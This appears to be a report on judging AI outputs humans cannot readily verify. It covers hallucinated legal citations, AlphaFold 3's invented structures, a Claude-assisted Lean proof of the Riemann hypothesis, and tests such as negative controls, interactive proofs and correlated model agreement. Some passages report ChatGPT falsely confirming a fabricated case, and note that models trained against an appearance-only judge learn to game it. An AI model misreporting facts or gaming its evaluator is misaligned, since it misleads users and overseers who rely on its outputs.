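In *Mata v. Avianca*, the attorney asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases it had fabricated was real, and the reply was yes. A search of legal databases was enough to show that the case didn't exist. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps an online list of court decisions about AI fabrications, which had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025. The list doesn't give a rate, because nobody knows how many lawyers used AI without it fabricating anything.

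In 2023, William Walters and Esther Isabelle Wilder had two versions of ChatGPT write 84 short literature reviews and looked up all 636 references. They found that 55 per cent of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18 per cent of those from GPT-4 were to works that didn't exist. Of the references to real works, 43 per cent of GPT-3.5's and 24 per cent of GPT-4's contained substantial errors. Both models are long out of date, and many chatbots can look up a reference before giving it, so current rates are probably lower.

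Looking things up doesn't eliminate hallucinations. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested commercial legal research tools that search real case law before answering. The tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of questions, sometimes by citing a real case that didn't support the answer.

A sentence with an invented reference may still be true, but the reference adds nothing to the case for it.

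### Structures that AlphaFold 3 invented

Many proteins have stretches with no fixed shape, which biologists call intrinsically disordered regions. AlphaFold 3 sometimes gives these regions a compact structure. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, attribute this to the program's method, which starts with random atom positions and removes the randomness step by step. This produces sharp local detail even where the network's prediction is uncertain. They reduced the problem by adding to the training data predictions from an older program, which shows disordered regions as long, loose loops. AlphaFold 3 usually marks the remaining false structures as very low confidence.

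*Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (Gopalan and Narayanan, 2025) compared the model's predictions with laboratory evidence for 72 proteins. It treated a confidence score above 70 out of 100 as a prediction of fixed structure and a lower score as a prediction of disorder. By this standard, the predictions matched the evidence for 68 per cent of the amino acids and were hallucinations for 22 per cent.

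The 22 per cent includes amino acids that have a fixed structure but received a low score, which is excessive caution rather than invention. Gopalan and Narayanan also chose proteins that were more than 75 per cent disordered, so the rate for ordinary proteins is probably much lower.

The remaining 10 per cent is more relevant to the unrecognised-knowledge claim. In these cases, AlphaFold 3 predicted a fixed structure for regions that are disordered in isolation but can form a structure in some conditions, such as when they bind another molecule. The predicted shape may therefore be one that the region takes only in those conditions. Abramson and colleagues give a clearer example, the protein cereblon, which is open by itself and closed when a drug binds to it. AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases, so it is right only when the drug is bound.

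Another possible example comes from AntiFam, a database of sequences that biologists believe are not real proteins but mistakes in reading genes. In theory, such sequences shouldn't fold, but Orr and Bateman (2026), in *Folding the unfoldable 2*, found that AlphaFold 3 and two other predictors often gave short ones high confidence scores. By comparing two kinds of confidence score, they identified one AntiFam entry that may be a real protein and two entries in Swiss-Prot, a respected protein database, that may be spurious. If experiments confirm that the AntiFam entry is real, a network's output will have helped correct a human mistake. It makes sense to wait for those experiments, because many short spurious sequences also scored highly.

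### Why the failures have to be counted

If a model guessed the birthdays of 10,000 strangers at random, about 27 guesses would be right. A web page that listed only those 27 would look like strong evidence of hidden knowledge, although the model had none. With the other 9,973 guesses included, readers could see that the model did no better than chance.

Several of the examples above come with complete counts:

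| Output | Success rate | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's physics answers | 49 of 50 | Matched the experts' corrected solutions |
| GLM 5.3's physics answers | 21 of 50 | Matched the experts' corrected solutions |
| Models' choices on BrainBench | 81% | Picked the published result |
| First hallucinated proteins | 27 of 129 | Well-behaved protein with the expected spectrum |
| Symmetrical groups, original sequences | 0 of 150 | Expected size and spectrum |
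| Symmetrical groups, new sequences | At least 21 of 96 | Right number of chains |
| GPT-4's references in 2023 | 82% | The cited work existed |

How good a success rate is depends on how much harm the failures do. A protein designer can work with one success in five, because laboratory tests identify the failures and the designer discards them. But a lawyer is in serious trouble if only 82 per cent of the references in a brief are real, unless someone checks every reference before the brief goes to court.

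These rates cover all the outputs in each test, but the unrecognised-knowledge claim is about the ones that people reject. Estimating how often rejected outputs are right would require testing a random sample of them. The physics study comes closest to this. Its organisers rechecked Astra's apparent errors and found that most were correct. That rate applies to a very accurate model doing calculations with definite answers, so it would be a mistake to apply it to GLM's physics, let alone to a chatbot's claims about a stranger's life.

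### Rathkopf on using models that hallucinate

In *From Hallucination to Reliability*, Rathkopf (2026) asks how scientists can gain knowledge from models that will always produce some hallucinations. He defines a hallucination as an output that unintentionally misrepresents the thing under study, where the error comes from the model's generating process rather than its data or input. A deliberate simplification, such as ignoring friction, doesn't count.

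Rathkopf rejects defining hallucinations as outputs unlike the training data. Sumukh Aithal and colleagues use such a definition for image generators, calling an output a hallucination when the probability density of real data at that output is at or below a small threshold. In their experiments, a filter that measured the instability of the model's predictions removed 95 per cent of these outputs. Rathkopf objects that scientists want models to find things that aren't in the data, and a filter of this kind could remove discoveries along with errors. Defenders of the unrecognised-knowledge claim have a similar worry, and here it seems justified. But Rathkopf would compare outputs with the world, so an unusual output still has to be accurate.

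He thinks some hallucinations are inevitable because the training data can't cover every possibility. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences of 100 amino acids, for example, and no data set could show which parts of that range are realistic. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations aren't inevitable for language models, because they can answer "I don't know". A model that has to produce a complete protein structure can't so easily withhold an answer, although a low confidence score for part of the structure serves a similar purpose.

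Rathkopf concludes that scientists should judge the whole procedure around a model, not just the model. AlphaFold 3 generates several candidate structures for a protein, and a separate part of the network, trained to predict errors, helps to rank them. The ranking also penalises overlapping atoms and favours structures that expose more of their surface to water, as disordered regions usually do. The user sees the top-ranked candidate, with a confidence score for each part. False structures still occur, but fewer of them reach the user without a warning.

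His other example, a weather model called SEEDS, doesn't try to remove hallucinations. It takes a few conventional forecasts and quickly generates many more, typically 512 in all. Some might be physically impossible, for instance because they pair a temperature with an air pressure that can't occur with it. Nobody can check every such combination, but forecasters use the share of forecasts that predict rain, and one bad forecast out of 512 changes that share by at most 0.2 percentage points. Tolerating bad forecasts works only if they are uncommon and don't all err in the same direction, so the developers also checked the resulting probabilities against past weather.

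The philosopher Eamon Duede argues that AI only suggests hypotheses, and that later experiments provide the justification. On that view, hallucinations do little harm as long as someone tests the output. Rathkopf replies that scientists already judge reliability when they decide which outputs to pursue, and that filtering out errors makes the whole process more reliable. The 150 failed protein designs support him. Laboratory tests caught all of them, but a second structure predictor could have flagged most of them before anyone ordered a gene.

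Rathkopf's solution depends on people already knowing a lot about the subject. AlphaFold 3's ranking uses established facts about disordered regions, and SEEDS relies on what meteorologists know about forecasting. Where people lack such knowledge, he says, a reliable procedure may be impossible to build. That is a problem for the unrecognised-knowledge claim, because the further an output lies beyond human understanding, the less knowledge people have to filter it with. They would have to test its consequences instead.

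## A computer-checked proof that is hard for people to follow

Mathematics is a partial exception to Rathkopf's warning, because a program can check a proof that nobody understands. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. It consisted of 17,374,215 lines of code for Lean, a proof checker, according to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians come to accept proofs. A four-page note described some of the ideas, but there was no paper. Of the AI outputs in this report, this proof comes closest to being correct but incomprehensible.

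Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all those other points have a real part of 1/2.

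The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula estimates 78,628, which is 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error is less than (√x × ln x) / (8π) for every x from 2,657 upwards. For a million, that limit is about 550. Mathematicians could check this for particular values of x, but until somebody proved the hypothesis, they couldn't rule out an error above the limit at some larger x.

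The proof adapts a method that Stepanov devised for a similar hypothesis about finite number systems. To show that an equation has a limited number of solutions, he built a polynomial with a repeated zero at each solution, as (x − 3)² has at 3. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so if each of N solutions counts as m zeros, N is at most D/m. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that the new proof imitates one with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Alpöge credits Claude with working out that the chain should have about √X steps for a sum over primes of length X.

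### The joke about 250,000 pages

Alpöge wrote in his note that a prose version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. He didn't publish it because he thought it inappropriate to post a "massive unreadable travesty" of AI slop. Three days later he admitted on X that the length was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his explanation, "I find big number extremely hilarious", and gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Alpöge said he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, so he made the text as long as he could. Adrien (2026), in *Hypothèse de Riemann*, points out that the joke was about the written version, not the validity of the proof.

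Alpöge suspects that most of the material is unnecessary, so neither figure is a good measure of how hard the mathematics is. Still, a mathematician who read 80 pages a day would need about two years to read 60,000.

The Lean code was hardly easier to read. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one of its more than 175,000 files contained comments. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), an independent audit of the code, lists intermediate results with names such as "slot_mv_extension_with_origin_geo_cl". Alpöge himself wrote that he hadn't yet mastered the argument.

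### What a proof checker does

In Lean, a statement is a specification and a proof is an object that has to meet it. For example, a proof of "if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true" is a rule that takes a proof of p followed by a proof of q and returns them in the opposite order. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, checks that the first item returned is a proof of q and the second a proof of p, without any information about what p and q mean. If the rule returned the proofs in their original order, the kernel would reject it because the first item would be a proof of p instead of q.

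Alpöge's code contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas (intermediate results), and the kernel checks them all in this way, regardless of who or what wrote them. Lean users also rely on programs that search for proofs automatically. These programs can contain mistakes without doing harm, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

A user can still mislead people without breaking the kernel's rules. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. A user could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. So even when code passes Lean, someone has to check what it assumed and what it proved.

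### Buzzard's four questions

On 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises the questions and the answers that Lean's users found.

A kernel can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the ordinary one, since a proof of the wrong statement passes just as easily as a proof of the right one. However, the statement Alpöge proved was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and specialists had written and examined it years earlier.

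The zeta function becomes infinite at s = 1 and has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere and so assigns one. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that an early version of the formal Riemann hypothesis depended on this value, which nobody had chosen. If it had been zero, the point 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal statement would have been false only because of the assigned value. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes s = 1.

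Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, combined Alpöge's theorem with existing Lean proofs to derive Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis but doesn't mention the zeta function. Under this inequality, the sum of the divisors of any whole number n above 5,040 is less than about 1.781 × n × ln ln n. The divisors of 10,080, for example, add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,878. Sceptics who distrust Lean's definition of the zeta function can instead check that this simpler statement means what it should.

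Sutherland compiled every file of the code and found no errors, and others repeated this on their own machines. According to Jay, compiling took about 21 hours on a powerful rented computer.

Two separate tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and confirmed that they were the same. This check matters because an author could change the definition of the zeta function and prove something trivial under the old name. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a search of the code found no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

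A strange definition deeper in the proof would matter less. If the code defined a condition that everything satisfies, lemmas about it would be empty and their names might mislead a reader. But the final theorem doesn't mention the condition, so it would still follow from the axioms.

To check whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel, people ran it through several kernels that different programmers had written independently, in different programming languages. All of those that finished accepted it. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. For a bug to explain these results, every kernel that accepted the proof would need to have a bug that this proof happened to exploit.

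On 21 November, the Mathlib Initiative and the Lean FRO, a non-profit organisation that develops Lean, said in a joint statement that they had "full confidence" in the proof. Fukui reports that it met all four of Buzzard's criteria.

### Shorter versions and written accounts

Volunteers tried to shrink the code by deleting everything that the final theorems didn't use. Jay reports that this would have removed only about 8 per cent, and that the reduced version never compiled. The final argument took up 6.6 per cent of the code. The rest consisted of tools for that argument, including well-established theories that nobody had yet added to Mathlib.

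Rewriting worked much better. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two new versions, again made using Claude. One has about 76,000 lines of code, not counting comments and blank lines, and an ordinary computer can check it in an hour or two. The other has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be easier to read, with explanations and a guide to its structure.

Mathematicians also began to write the proof out in words. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo produced a 265-page guide to the argument for the zeta function, but it relies on thirteen assumptions that it doesn't prove. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) follows Sernau's shorter version and gives a complete proof in more than 550 pages, using only results from the existing literature. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation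 but leaves one of the necessary bounds unproved. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof.

So within two weeks, specialists had an account they could read. Jay had estimated from the figure of 250,000 pages that the compact code corresponded to a written proof of just under 1,300 pages. The same calculation with 60,000 pages gives about 310. The length of Liu's version is between these two estimates.

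The Lean check doesn't cover Liu's text, which makes no use of the Lean code, so mathematicians will have to check the text in the usual way. This distinction had already mattered for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the written proof with the accompanying Lean proof and found that the two didn't correspond. The Lean check was sound, but it didn't verify the written proof.

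### A readable draft with problems

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted another proposed proof of the same hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written its 940 pages without AI, and the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. Vakil had planned to release it a year later. About eight hours after posting it, he added that several people had told him about problems they had found in the argument with the help of AI models.

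Masullo's draft was in ordinary mathematical prose, which helped readers find its problems quickly. Alpöge's proof was almost unreadable, and nobody has found an error in it. The comparison is a little unfair to Masullo, who had to publish early. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Masullo himself said the manuscript was far from ready. Reported problems also aren't always fatal. In 1993 a reviewer's questions exposed a gap in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired it a year later.

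Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, gives a smaller example from his own work. He wrote a 60-page argument that no three-by-three magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. A reviewer doubted it without finding a mistake and suggested that he formalise it in Lean. When he tried this with the help of AI coding agents, one step failed. His manuscript had relied on certain polynomials not being squares of other polynomials, but the proof needed them never to take square values. The polynomial t² + 1 isn't the square of another polynomial, but it equals 1, a square number, when t is 0. The sentence containing the mistake was readable, and Fukui had written it himself, but he noticed the gap only when he had to state the missing claim separately in Lean.

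Mathematicians had trouble reading some proofs long before they used language models. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges. The proof had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees reportedly said they were only 99 per cent certain of it, because they couldn't check all the computations. Although a human reader had found the gap in Wiles's proof, only a computer could finish checking this one. Hales and others then wrote a formal proof that a computer could check, which they completed in 2014.

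### What mathematicians gained

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that people must be able to share and understand a proof, and that it should give them insight into why a theorem is true. They value proof because it frees mathematicians from relying on testimony, since a reader can in principle check each step alone. They accept that a machine can check a formal proof even if no one understands it, but think that the large number of AI formalisations may lead mathematicians to reconsider what they want from a proof.

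"Empty" is too strong a word, though their account does explain why many mathematicians were unhappy. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalised form, which Alpöge also proved for a large family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Those results no longer depend on an unproved assumption. For example, a fast test for prime numbers that Gary Miller published in 1976 is guaranteed to be correct only if the generalised hypothesis holds. Mathematicians could already follow the argument for Miller's test, and they now have that guarantee without needing to read Alpöge's code.

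The contrast with testimony is also less sharp than De Toffoli and Duede suggest. The original proof classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetry groups, is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred people. According to Fukui, no referee read all of it, so a mathematician who relies on it takes a great deal on trust. Someone who checks Alpöge's proof with a kernel has to trust the software and the hardware, but doesn't have to take Alpöge's word for anything.

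De Toffoli and Duede's claim about insight is better supported. Fukui uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between knowing that the theorem is true and understanding why. He argues that nobody can apply the idea of a chain of √X theta lifts to another problem until somebody understands why it works. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a Lean certificate the strongest check available but expects distilling the ideas to take years. His forecast could still be right despite a 550-page account, because readers can have a complete argument and still be unsure which steps matter.

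Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, compared three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November by how "digested" they were. He ranked a readable proposed proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, as the most digested. A readable but incomplete proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came next, and Alpöge's proof, which existed only in Lean, came last. This ranking seems more useful than arguing over whether the Lean code counts as a "proof", because people can make a result more digested by explaining it, as Liu, Rubinstein and Sernau have already done with Alpöge's.

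Length might be a rough measure of how far a result has moved towards something people can follow. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, proposes that a proof is easier to understand when it is short relative to a library of concepts readers already know. A proof that can refer to "prime numbers" is shorter than one that has to define them each time. Letovsky suggests that a long machine proof may have a much easier equivalent, and the rewriting of Alpöge's code supports this. But Sernau's readable version contains about four times as much code as the compact one. Past a certain point, shortening a proof removes things that help people follow it.

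### Recognised within a day

The proof shows that AI output can be correct even when nobody can explain it from beginning to end. That supports part of the unrecognised-knowledge claim, but people didn't mistake this proof for a hallucination. Mathematicians had understood the theorem for 167 years. People announce proofs of the Riemann hypothesis every year and nearly all are wrong, so mathematicians had reason to be suspicious. They accepted this one within about a day because they could check it.

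The proof also doesn't seem to need concepts that people can't form. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Zador, who isn't a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as anyone can yet tell, it required no new kind of mathematics. In March 2026, Tao thought that a problem like this would probably need either a new kind of mathematics or a new link between distant fields. The proof is extremely long and combines its ingredients in a new way, but people invented the main ones, including theta lifts.

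Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that Alpöge's proof may be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's move 37. Both surprised experts, but move 37 came from a neural network's evaluation of positions, which nobody could read as an argument, whereas every step of the proof is in the code and a person can ask why any step follows.

Defenders of the unrecognised-knowledge claim could fairly point out that if Alpöge had released only the prose, most readers would have ignored it, even if the argument was sound. Readers would have seen tens of thousands of pages that Alpöge compared to slop, and without the Lean code they would have had no practical way to tell the argument from a wrong proof of the same length.

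Fukui raises a similar doubt about the code. He points out that the kernel would have accepted the same files from an unknown author, but that dozens of people might not have used their computers to check them. A correct proof could then have gone unrecognised for a long time because nobody had run the check, even though anyone with a suitable computer could have done so without understanding the proof.

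## How to tell useful output from gibberish

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came with code that anyone could check by running a program. Most output that people can't follow comes with no such check, so readers can judge it only by its appearance. The neuroscientists Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) explain in *Phantom Evidence* that the strength of this evidence depends largely on how often gibberish looks the same.

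They measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(observation if true) / P(observation if false)

The odds after an observation are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. If the odds were 1 to 100 and the ratio is 10, they become 10 to 100. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the observation is no evidence either way.

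### What a senseless appearance is worth

Suppose that 1 output in 1,000 holds a truth beyond human understanding. Suppose also that 90 per cent of these outputs look senseless to people, and so do 30 per cent of the rest. A batch of 100,000 outputs would then contain:

| | Total | Look senseless |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a truth beyond us | 100 | 90 |
| Hold no such truth | 99,900 | 29,970 |

Of the 30,060 outputs that look senseless, 90, or about 0.3 per cent, would hold a hidden truth. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3, or 3, so looking senseless triples the probability that an output holds a hidden truth, but only from 0.1 per cent to 0.3 per cent.

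These figures are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. Someone who believed that 1 output in 10 held a hidden truth would get 25 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent, but much of that would come from the starting assumption. Assuming that hidden truths always look senseless raises the ratio only from 3 to 3.3. The ratio would be large only if errors and gibberish rarely looked senseless.

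People also make the opposite mistake of treating a convincing appearance as a sign of truth. Kamitani and Shirakawa cite an experiment in which reviewers mistook 32 per cent of scientific abstracts written by ChatGPT for genuine ones. Even if the reviewers had accepted every genuine abstract, they would have been only about three times as likely to accept a genuine abstract as one written by ChatGPT.

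Kamitani and Shirakawa give another example from their own field, in which researchers use recordings of a person's brain activity to reconstruct pictures the person has seen. The software often includes an image generator that produces realistic pictures whatever the recording contains. Suppose a reconstruction looks realistic 95 per cent of the time if it draws on the brain activity and 90 per cent of the time if it doesn't. The ratio is then 1.06, so realism is almost worthless as evidence. A harder test is to use the reconstruction to pick out the original picture from 100 candidates. If a genuine reconstruction succeeds 90 per cent of the time and a spurious one succeeds 1 per cent of the time, by luck, the ratio is 90.

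### Phantom evidence

Kamitani and Shirakawa use "phantom evidence" to mean the gap between how strong evidence seems and how strong it is. Suppose a reader assumes that gibberish would look as good as a particular output only once in a million times. If useful output looks this good 90 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio seems to be 900,000. But if gibberish actually looks this good once in 50 times, the ratio is only 45.

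Choosing the best of several attempts weakens the evidence further. If someone runs the model 20 times and shows only the most impressive result, the chance that at least one empty output impresses the reader is 1 − (1 − 1/50)²⁰, or about 33 per cent. The ratio then falls to 2.7. A reader who sees one output and doesn't know about the other 19 can't correct for this.

Polishing the output doesn't help either. Rewriting a baffling page in beautiful prose doesn't make it better evidence unless the model draws on new information about the subject.

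Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend a negative control, which means running the whole procedure on cases where there is no knowledge behind the output. To test baffling prose, researchers could have a model write pages of deliberately empty jargon and mix them with the pages that someone believes are profound. If the proposed test passes both kinds equally often, passing it is no evidence that a page is profound. Kamitani and Shirakawa admit that a clean control isn't always possible, because it can be hard to remove the truth from an output without changing anything else.

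### Checking without understanding

A colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him. A friend with normal sight says that one is red and the other green. To find out whether the balls differ, he shows her one, puts both behind his back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to show her the same ball or the other. He then asks her whether he switched. If the balls are identical, she can only guess, with a one in two chance of being right each round. Her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is then 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

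Suppose that somebody devises an equally strict test for the senseless-looking outputs in the earlier example. Outputs that hold a hidden truth always pass, and the others pass each round only half the time. The probability that an output holds a hidden truth then rises as follows:

| Rounds passed | Probability of a hidden truth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 9% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 15 | 99.0% |
| 20 | 99.97% |

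With a test this strict, the starting assumption matters much less. Even if only 1 output in a million contained a hidden truth, a senseless-looking output that passed 20 rounds would have about a 76 per cent chance of containing one.

The colour-blind man ends up almost certain that the balls differ, though he still can't see any difference. But he has learned only that his friend can tell them apart, and she may not be doing it by colour. She could be using a scratch that he hasn't noticed, or reading the answer from his face. Kamitani and Shirakawa mention Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in the early twentieth century for seeming to do sums by tapping its hoof. It was responding to small movements that its questioners made without realising.

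The same kind of test could work on an AI model. Suppose a model divides tissue samples into two groups that look the same to every pathologist. Researchers could hide the labels, pick samples at random and ask the model which group each belongs to. If it kept answering correctly, the groups would really differ. The difference might still be an artifact of the kind Buckner describes, such as a dye that only one hospital uses, so the researchers would need to prepare all the samples the same way.

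### Interactive proofs

The ball test is a simple interactive proof, a procedure in which a checker with limited abilities questions a powerful prover that the checker doesn't trust. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains it in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) with a story about the wizard Merlin and King Arthur. Merlin says that two networks, each with about 10,000 points joined by lines, are truly different, meaning that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. There are far too many relabellings for Arthur to try them all, so he does this instead:

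1. He secretly picks one of the two networks at random and scrambles its labels.
2. He shows Merlin the scrambled network and asks which of the two it came from.
3. If the networks are different, Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, always answers correctly. If they are the same, nothing in the scrambled copy shows where it came from, and he is right only half the time.
4. Arthur repeats this until luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

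Arthur learns that the networks differ, but not why. He can't convince anyone else with the record of questions and answers, because he could have invented it. His own confidence depends on Merlin being unable to see which network Arthur picked.

Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs work for every yes-or-no question that a computer could settle using a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. One example is whether a particular player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, even on a huge board.

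A related method lets someone who has a mathematical proof convince experts of this without showing it to them. In 2011, Aaronson gave the example of a person who had proved the Riemann hypothesis and feared that the experts would steal the credit. The person encrypts the proof in many small pieces and reveals a few that the experts choose, then repeats this with fresh encryption. The method assumes that the experts can't break the encryption.

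These methods work only for claims precise enough that a false one leads to wrong answers. Arthur can mark Merlin's answers because he knows which network he scrambled. He couldn't test a page of baffling prose about the nature of progress this way until somebody worked out what the page claims and what would count as getting it wrong.

A true claim can fail such a test, because real models don't have Merlin's unlimited power. A model might state a truth but be unable to answer the questions that would confirm it, just as a person can remember a theorem but not its proof.

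Training a model to pass a test can also make the test unreliable. A model rewarded for satisfying a judge who sees only how the output looks will learn to produce whatever satisfies the judge, so Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend keeping such a judge out of training. A proof checker such as Lean is much safer to train against, because the dependable way to pass is to produce a valid proof.

### Prediction and intervention

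A claim about the world often makes predictions, and people can check these even if they can't follow the claim. Suppose that a model produces an unreadable formula for which patients a drug will help. A theorem by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, which Aaronson explains, gives the number of cases needed to test it. Let H be the number of candidate formulas under consideration, ε the error rate that doctors would tolerate, and δ the risk they accept of being misled. The number of cases is:

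m = (1/ε) × ln(H/δ)

With 1,000 candidate formulas, a tolerable error rate of 1 per cent and a 1 per cent risk of being misled, doctors need about 1,150 test cases. If a formula gets all of those cases right, they can be 99 per cent confident that it will be right at least 99 per cent of the time, even if nobody knows why it works. With a million candidates, the number of cases needed rises only to about 1,840.

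The theorem requires the list of candidates to be fixed before the results come in. Otherwise someone could write a formula that contains the results. The theorem also requires future cases to come from the same population as the test cases. A formula that works for adults in Vienna might fail for children, or for adults in Lagos. Aaronson considers this second requirement the theorem's most serious drawback. The theorem applies to a student preparing for an exam with last year's questions, but not to Einstein predicting a new kind of phenomenon.

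A successful prediction also doesn't show what causes what. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing its needle down won't produce one. To find out whether a change has an effect, researchers have to make the change in some cases, leave others alone and compare the results.

Such an experiment can show that a model's recommendation works without showing that its reasons are right. Suppose a model recommends a mixture of ten compounds and gives 40 pages of reasons that nobody can follow. In a trial, patients who take the mixture recover faster than patients who take a placebo. Doctors now have good reason to use the mixture, but the 40 pages could still be nonsense, and only one of the compounds might be causing the improvement. A trial can also miss effects that take years to appear. A treatment for ageing could do well in a two-year trial and cause harm after twenty years. Other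 outputs, such as a design for a new virus, are too dangerous to test.

### When models agree

If people can't judge an output, other models might be able to. Agreement between two models is strong evidence if they make mistakes independently, but usually they don't. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

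share that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 4 per cent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 9.8 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family when they read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. For models from different families the average was 0.26, which would lower the rate in this example only to 8.2 per cent. When the researchers used the models' written answers instead, as much as 37 per cent of what two models agreed on was false.

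Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Imagination*, come closest to a negative control for agreement between models. They had 13 models invent multiple-choice questions about concepts that don't exist, and mark one of the four options as correct. Other models then tried to answer. They chose the marked option 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. When a model first wrote a paragraph about its invented concept and based the question on it, the figure rose to 86 per cent, even though the answering models never saw the paragraph.

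These models were agreeing on answers to questions about invented concepts. Even if they always agreed on real facts, agreement would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.9 at the first rate and 1.2 at the second. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at recognising invented concepts. Zhou and colleagues could explain only part of the agreement. For example, the marked option was often the longest, but always choosing the longest would not have produced such high scores.

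Adding more models doesn't help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation φ between their errors was 0.391. For k models, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

The nine models' votes were worth only about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 per cent.

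Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people, so the study can't show whether the models were sometimes right and the people wrong. On 51 of the 1,000 questions, all nine models disagreed with the majority. In about half of these wrong answers, the models reported a contradiction where people saw none, which looks more like a shared tendency than unrecognised knowledge.

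A majority vote of several models can be less accurate than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, suggests several reasons models might agree on an error, including shared bias, a memorised rule of thumb and a preference for options in a certain position.

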